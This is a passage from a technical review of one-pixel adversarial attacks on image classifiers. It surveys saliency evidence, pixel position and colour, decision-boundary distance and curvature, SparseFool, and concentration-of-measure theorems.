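Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, tested the hypothesis on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They compared saliency maps before and after an attack that changes a few pixels, though they don't state how many. They also used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolution layer by their influence on a class's score. In the saliency maps for the predicted class, the bright areas moved towards the changed pixels. In the Grad-CAM maps, the bright areas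 sometimes moved towards those pixels and sometimes away. Kotyan and Vargas took both as support for the hypothesis, which makes it hard to know what result would have counted against it.

The maps for the true class changed very little, so that class's score still depended on the same parts of the image. This does not fit well with the idea that the attack draws the network away from the object. Most of the change was in the map for the wrong class, which is not surprising if the new pixel raised that class's score.

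The evidence is a few successful examples judged by eye, with no failed changes for comparison. Propagation maps also looked convincing until Vargas and Su compared them with failed changes.

Researchers also disagree about whether saliency maps made with guided backpropagation depend on what the network has learned. Kotyan and Vargas used this method, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that guided backpropagation still produced almost the same maps. Such maps would reveal more about the edges in the image than about the network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports a separate check in which guided backpropagation did depend on the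 weights. Until this disagreement is settled, the Grad-CAM results are safer to rely on than those from guided backpropagation.

Wang, Sun and Wang found that changes in highly salient areas are more likely to succeed, and Morshed and colleagues list a success rate of 79.3% for these areas. This supports a link between saliency and vulnerable positions, but there could also be a simpler explanation, which is that changing a pixel in an area that strongly influences the score is more likely to change the label. Testing the hypothesis itself would require measuring how much the saliency map changes in successful and failed attacks on images with similar margins.

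### On the object and off it

The successful changes in Vargas and Su's averages were mostly near the centre of the image. Possible reasons include that photographers tend to put the object in the middle and that pixels at the edge have fewer paths into the network. With 3-by-3 filters and the usual padding of zeros around the image, an inner pixel has 81 paths through two layers and a corner pixel has 25.

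In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separated each photograph into foreground and background. They then ran the one-pixel search on the whole image, the foreground only and the background only, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and 420 ImageNet images for each network.

| Network | Whole image | Foreground only | Background only |
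|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

On every network, searching only the foreground succeeded nearly as often as searching the whole image, while searching only the background worked on less than two thirds as many images. The last two rows are based on very few cases. For ResNet-50, the background figure is four images.

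Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the foreground containing more meaningful information, but they did not control for the size of the two regions or their distance from the centre. Part of the difference may come from the foreground having more pixels to try, but if it was usually the smaller region, its pixels are even more vulnerable than the table suggests.

Changing one background pixel was enough to change VGG-16's classification of nearly one in five CIFAR-10 images. Most of these images were probably also vulnerable to a change on the object. If the whole-image search found every image that either the object-only or the background-only search found, at least 16.4% of the images were vulnerable in both regions, which is nine tenths of those vulnerable in the background. Changing a background pixel therefore seems to work mainly on images that are already easy to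 fool.

### Colours and positions in tissue images

*Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of colour and position, and it examines the medical classifier that detects dividing cells. It analysed 3,871 changes that lowered the classifier's confidence in a dividing cell to below 90%. This is a loose definition of success, since many of these changes did not flip the label.

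The images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the median position of the changed pixel was (32, 30), almost exactly in the middle. The positions had a standard deviation of 8 to 9 pixels in each direction, compared with about 18 if they had been spread evenly. Alatalo and colleagues think the likely cause is preprocessing that centres the cell in each image. The changed pixel was typically yellow, as in the first report on these attacks, with a median blue value of 37. Dividing cells appear as dark patches, and pixels that differed more from the surrounding colours generally worked better, though some that differed greatly had little effect because they were in the wrong place.

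The 319 changes that made normal tissue look more like a dividing cell to the classifier were also near the centre, but their colours varied widely. The best colour therefore depends on what the classifier has learned to detect, and yellow may have no special effect on other classifiers.

The positions also formed a checkerboard pattern. In 5,334 of the 5,343 images of dividing cells, the best pixel the search found had an even row number and an even column number, though only a quarter of all pixels do. Alatalo and colleagues checked their code and then confirmed the pattern by brute force. They suspect the network's stride of 2 causes it. A filter that moves two positions at a time always lines up with the image in the same way, so a weakness in one of its weights recurs at every second pixel. In the extreme case of a 1-by-1 filter with stride 2, the layer ignores three quarters of the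 positions.

This is better evidence than the locality test that a network's filters help determine which pixels are vulnerable. But it shows that a pixel can be vulnerable when its neighbours aren't. All eight neighbours of a pixel with two even coordinates have at least one odd coordinate, so on this classifier the locality test would probably have given a much lower rate.

For the brute-force check, Alatalo and colleagues tried 140,608 colours at every pixel of a few images, which made about 576 million changed images per original. In one image, the best change lowered the confidence from 98.74% to 26.89%, and all the effective pixels were in the middle of the dark patch. In another, which had a larger patch, changing pixels in the middle had no effect, and the best change, at the edge of the patch, lowered the confidence only from 99.998% to 99.979%.

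On the logit scale, the pixel lowered the second image's score by about 2.4, nearly half the drop of 5.4 in the first image. Alatalo and colleagues nevertheless describe the second result as practically no change. The second image started with a lead of 10.8, compared with only 4.4 for the first.

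## How near the decision boundary is and how it is shaped

The top class's lead in logits corresponds to a distance between the image and the decision boundary. Whether changing one pixel moves the image across the boundary depends on that distance and on the boundary's orientation and curvature. Explanations that refer to the boundary's "shape" often don't distinguish these three factors.

### Closeness, tilt and curvature along one pixel's axis

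Let $d$ be the straight-line distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction of that point and the direction in which the pixel's colour moves. If the boundary is flat, the pixel reaches it after moving a distance

$$t = \frac{d}{\cos\theta}.$$

For the most harmful colour, this condition is the same as the earlier one for a linear network, where $\cos\theta$ is the pixel's share of the gradient's length. Typical one-pixel changes have a length of 0.8 to 1.0, so the label flips if $t$ is below about 0.9.

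Curvature adds a term. While the pixel moves a distance $t$, the image gets $t\cos\theta$ closer to the boundary and also moves $t\sin\theta$ sideways. Let $\kappa$ be the boundary's curvature in that sideways direction, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. It is positive if the boundary bends round the image and negative if it bends away. Near its closest point the boundary is roughly a parabola, and the pixel reaches it when

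$$t\cos\theta = d - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,(t\sin\theta)^2.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis is the pixel's value and the vertical axis represents all the other pixels. The pixel's value can change by 0.9 in this example.

| Boundary | $d$ | $\cos\theta$ | $\kappa$ | Pixel crosses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 (out of range) |
| Closer | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
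| Tilted to face the pixel's axis | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Curved round the image | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A one-pixel attack gives the same result in the last three cases. An attack that may change every pixel slightly can distinguish the case with the close boundary, where it needs a change of only 0.05, from the other two, where it needs 0.2. Curvature can also protect an image. If the close boundary bent away with $\kappa = -1.2$, no change to the pixel would reach it.

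### An experiment with a known boundary

Nobody knows where the true boundary between two classes of photographs lies. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses black-and-white images of a straight line through the centre, a simplified picture of a surgical instrument. Lines at angles between 0° and 40° belong to one class and all other lines to the other, so the true boundary is at exactly 0° and 40°.

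They generated every distinct image that their method allowed, at five sizes from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels and with angles in steps of 0.5°, 1° or 2°. This produced 15 sets of between 170 and 10,998 images. They trained five small convolutional networks on each set, 75 in all, and every network learned to classify all its images correctly. Then they flipped every pixel of every image, one pixel at a time, which produced about 70 million altered images per network for the largest set.

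All the networks had one-pixel adversarial examples, but only for lines close to 0° or 40°. The share of pixel flips that succeeded fell as the images grew. This does not necessarily mean that fewer images were vulnerable, because an 80 by 80 image has 25 times as many pixels to flip as a 16 by 16 one.

Two images in a set always differ in at least two pixels, because the lines are symmetrical. If two images on opposite sides of the true boundary differ in exactly two pixels, they are $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart. A network that labels both correctly must have its boundary somewhere between them, so at least one of them is within 0.71 of that boundary, which is less than the length of a single pixel flip (1).

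But the successful flips were mostly away from the line, which surprised Kügler and colleagues. If the networks' boundaries simply separated the two angles, the harmful pixels should be at the edges of the line, where a flip makes the angle harder to judge. A stray dot elsewhere leaves the angle as clear as before. Changes that have little to do with the difference between the classes must therefore be able to move an image across these networks' boundaries, and the image's closeness to the boundary doesn't explain this on its own.

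### Which classes turn into which

One-pixel changes work better between classes that look alike. Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel could make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog much more easily than for an automobile. For most pairs of classes, these changes succeeded about equally often in both directions. Both patterns would make sense if photographs of cats and dogs lie near the boundary between the two classes, on either side of it.

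There were exceptions. With the NiN network, ship images from the Kaggle set were easy to turn into other classes, but images of other classes were hard to turn into ships. On the original test set, ships often became airplanes, but airplanes rarely became ships. Su and colleagues suggest that a class is easy to leave and hard to enter when its region is long and thin and its images lie near the border. Images in a wide region can lie further from the border and are harder to change.

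A simpler possible explanation is that a network gives every image a slightly lower "ship" logit. This would shift the boundary towards the ships, making it easier to change a ship's classification and harder to get another image classified as a ship, whatever the region's shape. The exceptions also differed between networks, so they can't be due to the photographs alone.

There is also little evidence on individual pairs of classes. The targeted attacks on the original test set used 300 images, about 30 per class, and so few succeeded that each pair of original and target class had only one or two successes on average. The Kaggle experiment had about ten per pair, enough to show that cats and dogs are close but not to establish the shape of a region.

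### Near in many directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how close the boundary is in many directions. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's label. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. The table gives results for a network with ordinary training.

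| Direction | Boundary within 0.1 | Within 0.25 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46% of images | 98% | 100% |
| 5th | 17% | 92% | 100% |
| 10th | 12% | 89% | 100% |

A linear network could not produce this pattern. With ten classes, it has at most nine flat boundaries around an image. Once a search has found the shortest routes to all nine, any direction perpendicular to those routes runs parallel to every boundary and never reaches one. The later directions could reach a boundary only because the boundaries bend, unless the search had departed far from the shortest routes.

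Paiton and colleagues also tried random directions between the 50 they had found, and the distance to the boundary usually grew slowly and smoothly. They discarded directions whose boundary point fell outside the permitted range of pixel values, up to 60% of them on the ordinary network. Since longer changes are more likely to leave that range, the remaining distances may be too short on average.

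Their results and experiments on whole regions are further evidence against isolated pockets of misclassified images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths between images that an ImageNet network put in the same class. They tested 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one image was adversarial, and 1,000 in which one was altered random noise. In every case they found a path that stayed within the class, so adversarial images seem to belong to the same large region as real photographs of the class they are mistaken for.

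The paths between ordinary photographs were often straight. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between test images of ships stayed in the "ship" region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) adds evidence that any closed loop in a region can be shrunk to a point without leaving the region. None of these experiments used one-pixel examples, which lie much further from the original photograph than the usual adversarial images.

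### Boundary tilting

Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as certain fine patterns. Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction with little variation can bring the boundary much closer to the data with almost no loss of accuracy.

Their starting point is the boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them. Suppose the data have variance $v$ along that line and a much smaller variance $v_z$ in some perpendicular direction. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, tilting the boundary from angle $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_2$ changes the label of a share

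$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\varphi_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\varphi_1\right)\right]$$

of the images. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks by a factor of $\cos 9°/\cos 81°$, or about 6.

Training can cause such a tilt by fitting chance patterns in the data. In one test, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their artificial images with pure noise. A classifier trained with a suitable penalty on large weights tilted by only 3°. Without the penalty it tilted by 87°, because it relied on a direction that happened to separate even the noise images correctly.

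Tilting makes small changes to many pixels more effective when the direction with little variation is spread over the image. It helps a one-pixel attack only if that direction is close to a single pixel's axis. Tanay and Griffin produced such a case with handwritten 3s and 7s by dividing each pixel by its standard deviation before training. Pixels near the edge of the image are almost always black, so their standard deviations are tiny. If a pixel's standard deviation is 0.01, turning it from black to white changes it by 100 standard deviations. The classifier misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits, but a few edge pixels dominated its weights, and changing pixels outside the digit could change the label.

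Every pixel varies considerably across a collection of photographs, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Photographs therefore vary little along the direction that raises one pixel and lowers each of its eight neighbours by an eighth as much. Changing the middle pixel alone moves an image in almost the same direction ($\cos\theta = 0.94$), so a boundary tilted towards such a pattern would be very vulnerable to a one-pixel change. This would fit the successful dots away from the line in Kügler and colleagues' experiment, and the finding on tissue images that pixels contrasting with their surroundings generally worked better.

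The estimates from published distances rule out an extreme version of this for typical photographs. If the boundary were perpendicular to one such pattern, a single pixel would account for most of the gradient's length, but the steepest value seems to account for only 7% to 9%. The boundary could still tilt toward many of these patterns at once, with each pixel accounting for a small share of the gradient.

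Tanay and Griffin proved their result only for linear classifiers and present its extension to deep networks as a hypothesis. They also suspect that the strongest adversarial examples come from overfitting, where a network learns accidental features of its training images. Kügler and colleagues trained networks on every possible image, so there was no unseen image on which overfitting could show, but changing one pixel could still fool them. This is evidence against overfitting as a general explanation.

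### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give another reason for the boundary to lie close to the data. They start from the common assumption that natural images lie on or near a thin, lower-dimensional set, the data manifold. They picture this set as a flat sheet floating in a room, with images of cats and of guacamole scattered over it. They argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes below the cats and above the guacamole. In this model the boundary follows the sheet, whereas a person might expect it to cut through the sheet like a wall between the two groups.

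If the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, shallow dimples are enough to give each image the right label. The shortest way to fool the network is a small step off the sheet and through the dimple. The altered cat does not look like guacamole because the step does not lead towards real images of guacamole.

To test the model, Shamir and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used it to estimate the sheet's direction around each photograph. For CIFAR-10, the sheet had 128 dimensions in an image space of 3,072. An unrestricted attack needed a change of about 0.30 to fool the classifier. An attack restricted to directions off the sheet needed 0.305, and one restricted to the sheet needed 1.87, about six times as much.

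Much of that difference comes from the number of dimensions. If a flat boundary were oriented at random, an attack confined to a 128-dimensional sheet would need a change about $\sqrt{3072/128} = 4.9$ times as long as an unrestricted one. Shamir and colleagues found that adversarial changes on CIFAR-10 were 5.6 times as long as their component along the sheet, slightly more than the 4.9 expected for random changes. On MNIST and ImageNet, the ratio was lower than for random changes.

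The estimate of the sheet is also rough. The average CIFAR-10 photograph was 7.88 from its reconstruction, according to the paper, though the mean squared error it gives implies a distance of about 0.55. Both distances are larger than the 0.30 from the photograph to the boundary, so the sheet may run in a different direction at the photograph than at the reconstruction.

A one-pixel change easily leaves the sheet, since on average about 98% of its length is perpendicular to a 128-dimensional sheet in this space. But the real space has 2,944 perpendicular directions, so a pixel's axis may leave the sheet and still be almost parallel to the boundary. The three-dimensional picture can't show this because it has only one perpendicular direction, which leads straight towards the boundary or straight away from it. If the boundary faces a random one of the 2,944 directions, the strongest pixel has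 only about 7% of the gradient's length. To cross a boundary 0.30 away, it would have to move 0.30/0.07, or more than 4.

Shamir and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial changes look like noise supports the same conclusion. They expect each component of a typical change to be around $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length, or 1.8% for CIFAR-10. Their model therefore explains small changes spread over the image, but a one-pixel flip needs a further explanation, such as a pixel to which the classifier is unusually sensitive or a boundary that bends. Bending is plausible because the model specifies little about the boundary further from the sheet, where no training images shape it.

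### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary for LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and calculated how the boundary curves there in every direction along it. The curvature was close to zero in most directions but substantial in a few, and those few tended to be the same for different images.

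The directions in which the decision boundary curves most were taken from 100 training images and combined into a set of 200. Random noise restricted to these 200 directions changed labels far more often than noise restricted to the rest of the space. The component of an adversarial change along these directions was 60% to 64% of the change's total length, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two photographs.

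An average one-pixel change does no better than random noise, because its expected component is also $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or about 25%. Some pixels may do much better, because the most curved directions look like small striped patches at particular places in the image. If such a pattern were spread evenly over nine pixels, each would have a third of its length.

The sign of the curvature determines whether it helps the attack. Fawzi and colleagues write that the boundary near natural images is biased towards negative curvature, though a table in their paper gives the opposite sign. Paiton and colleagues also found mostly negative average curvature for networks with ordinary training, which in their convention means that the boundary tends to bend away from the image.

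That result applies to single pixels too. The boundary's curvature in the direction of a single pixel value, averaged over all 3,072 values, almost exactly equals its overall average curvature. If this average is negative, the curvature makes the average one-pixel change less likely to succeed. The earlier measurements of full pixel changes agree, since the pixels that looked most harmful did less damage than their slopes predicted. But Paiton and colleagues found both signs of curvature at every boundary point they examined, so the boundary may still bend towards changes in a few pixels.

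*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* explains that in a ReLU network, each class's region is a union of polyhedra, the many-dimensional counterparts of solids with flat faces. The decision boundary is flat on each face and bends only where faces meet. Paiton and colleagues used smooth ELU units to measure curvature because ELUs have second derivatives everywhere.

Curvature also seems to be related to robustness in general. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports this connection in ordinary and robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using estimates that need only the networks' outputs.

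### Using flatness to find sparse changes

If the boundary is nearly flat, finding a change to few pixels should be easy. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, built an attack on this idea. It first finds a nearby boundary point $x_B$ with a small change to the whole image, and calculates the direction $w$ that the boundary faces there. It then treats the boundary as a flat plane through $x_B$ and picks the pixel value $j$ with the largest component of $w$. To reach the plane, that value has to move by

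$$\frac{|w \cdot (x - x_B)|}{|w_j|},$$

which is the distance $d/\cos\theta$ again. If the value reaches the end of its permitted range first, the attack leaves it there and moves on to the value with the next largest component.

Many sparse changes fool a network only if pixel values can go outside the permitted range, making a pixel brighter than white or darker than black. An earlier version of the method ignored this limit and fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. When Modas and colleagues cut the altered values back to the permitted range, the success rate fell to 13%.

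In many cases, one pass of SparseFool failed to move the image across the boundary, which Modas and colleagues attribute to the boundary being "only locally flat". SparseFool therefore finds a new boundary point, fits a new plane and repeats the process until the label changes.

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool fooled two networks by changing a median of about 11 and 13 pixels respectively. When Modas and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack on 100 images, allowing more pixels until it succeeded, it needed only about two. SparseFool, which treats the boundary as flat, thus misses much sparser changes. The boundary's curvature is one possible reason. Another is that SparseFool aims well past the boundary to finish sooner, which adds pixels. On handwritten digits the order was reversed, with 13 pixels for SparseFool and 74 for the one-pixel attack.

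### A flat boundary and a nonlinear score

Nearly flat boundaries seem hard to reconcile with the poor first-order predictions for full pixel changes. One possible explanation is that the boundary is flat but the score is not. Write $F$ for the difference between the two highest logits and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives. Apart from the choice of sign, the boundary's curvature in a direction $v$ along it is

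$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|v\|^2\,\|\nabla F\|}.$$

Only the curvature of $F$ in directions along the boundary contributes to the boundary's own curvature, so $F$ can curve strongly in the direction across a flat boundary. Suppose the margin is $m = z + 5z^2$, where $z$ is the distance to a flat boundary. At $z = 0.2$ the margin is 0.4 and its slope is 3, so the first-order prediction puts the boundary 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13 away, although the true distance is 0.2.

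A flat boundary of this kind can explain why the predicted effects are the wrong size, but not why they rank the pixels in the wrong order. If the margin depends only on $z$ and always rises with it, the pixel with the largest predicted effect also has the largest true effect. But in the experiment on robust ImageNet networks, the predictions ranked the pixels barely better than chance. The surfaces of constant margin must therefore bend or change direction within the distance of a full pixel change, at least around the partly altered images in that experiment.

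The size of the change relative to the distance to the boundary better explains why one pixel can fool a classifier. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* found that the direction given by a first-order approximation often yields an accurate estimate of that distance, which is only around 0.1 for some CIFAR-10 networks. A one-pixel change is about nine times as long, though most of it runs parallel to the boundary.

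Very little curvature can then bring the boundary within reach of a single pixel. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away, a pixel whose component of the gradient is 7% of the gradient's length has to change by 1.43 to reach it, which is out of range. If the boundary bends towards the image with a curvature of just 0.09, a change of 0.9 is enough. This curvature corresponds to a radius of 11, more than 100 times the distance to the boundary, so it would hardly affect a small change to the whole image. A curvature of 2.5 in just one direction would also be enough if the pixel's axis had a component of a fifth of its length along that direction.

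The boundary's curvature in a given direction can decide whether changing one pixel flips the label, even if it seems negligible compared with the curvature in the most curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary point nearest to each image. A one-pixel change crosses the boundary much further from the image, and there seem to be no published curvature measurements at those crossing points.

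## How many pixels general theorems say must change

Distances and curvatures differ from network to network, but every classifier that uses more than one label has some inputs that one pixel can flip. If we replace the pixels of a photograph that a network labels "dog" with those of a photograph it labels "truck", one at a time, the first photograph becomes the second after at most 1,024 steps. The label must change at some step, and each step alters only one pixel. But the image just before the change is usually a patchwork of dog and truck, so showing that one pixel can flip a natural photograph takes a stronger argument.

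### Most of a cube is near the edge of a class

Suppose each pixel of a 1,024-pixel grey image is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier labels the image "light" if more than 512 pixels are lighter than mid-grey, and "dark" otherwise. An entirely black image needs 513 pixel changes to become "light". But the number of light pixels in a random image averages 512 with a standard deviation of only 16, so about 95% of images are within 32 pixel changes of the other label, and about 5% are within one.

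Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that something similar holds for regions of any shape. If a class's region fills at most half of the cube of possible images, the other labels fill at least half. The part with other labels can be enlarged by adding every image that at most $k$ pixel changes can move into it. An isoperimetric inequality, which sets a minimum on how much a set grows when it is enlarged, implies that in a cube with $n$ dimensions the enlarged part leaves out at most a share $2e^{-k^2/n}$ of the cube. Images of the class are correctly classified and safe from $k$ changes only if they lie in this remainder.

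Let $U$ be the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or vulnerable to $k$ pixel changes with probability at least

$$1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}.$$

The table gives this guarantee for 1,024 grey pixels in the most favourable case for the attacker, $U = 1$.

| Pixels changed | Guaranteed share of images misclassified or vulnerable |
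|---|---|
| 1 | none (the formula gives −1) |
| 27 | 2% |
| 32 | 26% |
| 48 | 79% |
| 64 | 96% |

The guarantee starts at 27 pixels and becomes substantial around $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a weaker theorem, which guarantees only that at least one image in the class is vulnerable. It requires at least $\sqrt{n \ln 2/2}$ changes, or 19 pixels here. Neither theorem predicts or rules out one-pixel examples.

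The count is the same for colour images. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the $\sqrt{n}$ rule holds for any input made of $n$ independent blocks, and a block can be a pixel with its three colour values. So for CIFAR-10, $n$ is the 1,024 pixels rather than the 3,072 colour values. However, the pixels in real images are far from independent.

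### Photographs fill very little of the cube

The density $U$ is 1 only if a class's images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and so look like random noise. If every pixel were confined to the darker half of its range, $U$ would be at least $2^{1024}$, and the guarantee would start at 853 changed pixels out of 1,024. With a third of the range, there would be no guarantee even if all the pixels were changed. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to be similar, which raises $U$ further.

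*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) shows that a classifier can resist changes to $k$ of an image's $n$ pixels only if at least one class has most of its images in a set whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-k^2/n}$. For one pixel out of 1,024, this factor is 0.999, so the requirement imposes almost no restriction.

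They also proved that a classifier can resist small pixel changes when the classes are far enough apart. Suppose each class has a set containing almost all its images, and few images of any class are within $2k$ pixel changes of another class's set. A classifier can then give each set's label to every image within $k$ changes of it, leaving almost no image vulnerable to $k$ changes. For one-pixel changes, it is enough that images of different classes differ in at least three pixels. Photographs of dogs and trucks differ in nearly all their pixels. The line images of Kügler and colleagues are an exception where two lines on opposite sides of the true boundary differ in only two pixels. Changing one of those pixels in either line can produce the same image, which can have only one label, so one of the two lines must be vulnerable.

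High dimension therefore does not force every possible classifier of ordinary photographs to have one-pixel adversarial examples, though a network may still fail to learn a classifier without them. In a simple model of noisy data, extra dimensions even help a classifier withstand a change to a single value. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani's earlier result on truncated sums had a limit of about $\sqrt{d}$ changed values out of $d$. Their *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends that result to many kinds of noise. The limit grows with $d$, so a single changed value is soon far below it.

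Experiments also suggest that the type of image matters more than its dimension. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits to 56 by 56 pixels, which gives 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, whether or not the two networks had trained on adversarial examples. The researchers' explanation is that photographs are more varied and less concentrated than digits.

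*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from samples how concentrated real image data are and concluded that concentration of measure, the effect behind the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, is not the sole reason for adversarial examples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that it is not an important factor on the image collections tested. When every value in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8 steps out of 255, concentration would still allow a classifier with an error rate as low as 6.3%. That figure applies to changes across the whole image, and the $\sqrt{n}$ rule gives even less reason to attribute one-pixel adversarial examples to concentration.

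### One coordinate and a pattern of signs

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) arrives at much smaller numbers. It first divides the input space with $m$ hyperplanes, the many-dimensional counterparts of flat planes. For each hyperplane, a weighted sum of the inputs is positive on one side and negative on the other. The $m$ signs together identify one cell of the space, and each cell may have any label.

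Let $M$ be the table of weights, with a row for each hyperplane and a column for each input, and let $b$ hold the constants. At a point $x$ the sums are $Mx + b$. Moving a distance $c$ in a direction $d$ changes them to

$$Mx + b + c\,Md.$$

When $c$ is large enough, the last term outweighs the rest, and the signs match those of $Md$. Changing $k$ inputs can therefore reach a chosen cell if some combination of $k$ columns of $M$ has that cell's signs.

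If only one input changes, its column of $M$ must have the right signs. For example, if the target cell is (+, −, +) and an input has weights 0.2, −1.5 and 0.7, raising that input far enough always leads into the cell. If the signs in $M$ are random, independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, a column matches a given pattern with probability $1/2^m$. Shamir and colleagues conclude that one input is likely to suffice when $n$ is larger than $2^m$. The odds are slightly better because lowering an input reverses the signs of its effects, so each column covers two patterns.

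| Hyperplanes | Sign patterns | Chance that one of 1,024 inputs works | Chance that one of 3,072 inputs works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 86% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Changing two inputs requires far fewer dimensions. In an experiment with random weights, 20 hyperplanes and 250 inputs, pairs of columns covered about 35% of the million patterns, and coverage rose quickly with more inputs.

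The first row is not a prediction for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 3,072 values, because ten hyperplanes are not the same as ten classes. In a linear classifier with ten classes, raising one value without limit makes the class with the largest weight for that value win, and lowering it without limit makes the class with the smallest weight win. With random weights, changing any one of about a fifth of the values could therefore produce a given label, even in a small image.

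Such changes would usually take the value far outside the permitted range. Suppose 3,072 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights come from a standard normal distribution and the constants are zero. A typical sum then has a size of about $\sqrt{3072/3} = 32$, but moving one value across its whole range changes the sum by only about 1. Reaching a distant cell could therefore require a pixel value dozens of times the permitted maximum.

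Random signs are also unrealistic for some classifiers. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for enlarged digits had smooth weights, so neighbouring pixels would have nearly the same signs. A thousand such columns contain far fewer different patterns than a thousand random ones.

### Eleven pixels for ten classes

For deep networks, Shamir and colleagues use a different argument. It starts with an image $x$ and any image $y$ that the network puts in the target class. Moving in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ changes all the pixels and makes the logits, one for each of the $m$ classes, follow a path of straight segments. They aim to make the logits follow the same path while changing only $m$ pixels of $x$.

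Inside one linear region of the network, the algorithm finds the pixel changes by solving $m$ equations with $m$ unknowns. An $m \times m$ matrix describes how the logits respond to the chosen pixels, and if it has an inverse, exactly one combination of pixel changes produces the next small step. When a ReLU unit switches or the path turns, the matrix or the direction changes, and the algorithm solves the equations again. At the end of the path, the altered $x$ has exactly the same logits as $y$. The L0 size counts each changed pixel only once, even though it may have changed thousands of times along the way.

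The algorithm can get stuck where a ReLU unit switches, if the equations on each side of the switching point lead back to the other side. Allowing one extra pixel to change gives a line of solutions instead of a single one, and part of that line lies on the far side. The algorithm may also take ever smaller steps towards a point short of the goal. Shamir and colleagues have no proof that this never happens, but restarting with random choices avoided it in their experiment.

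They tested the method on a handwritten-digit network with a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and an accuracy of 95.72%. The algorithm found no solution with 10 pixels, but with the 11 that varied most across the training images, it made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. Many of the 1,000 runs failed, but the successful ones matched all ten target logits. When the 7 was changed to a 3, for example, the logit for "3" rose from 2.37 to 18.69 and the logit for "7" fell from 11.98 to 4.52.

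Fooling this network may take fewer than 11 pixels, even though the algorithm failed with 10. The algorithm had to reproduce ten logits exactly, whereas a targeted attack only needs to make the target logit the highest. An untargeted attack needs even less, since it only has to push the margin below zero. By the same counting, changing a single value might be enough to meet that one condition.

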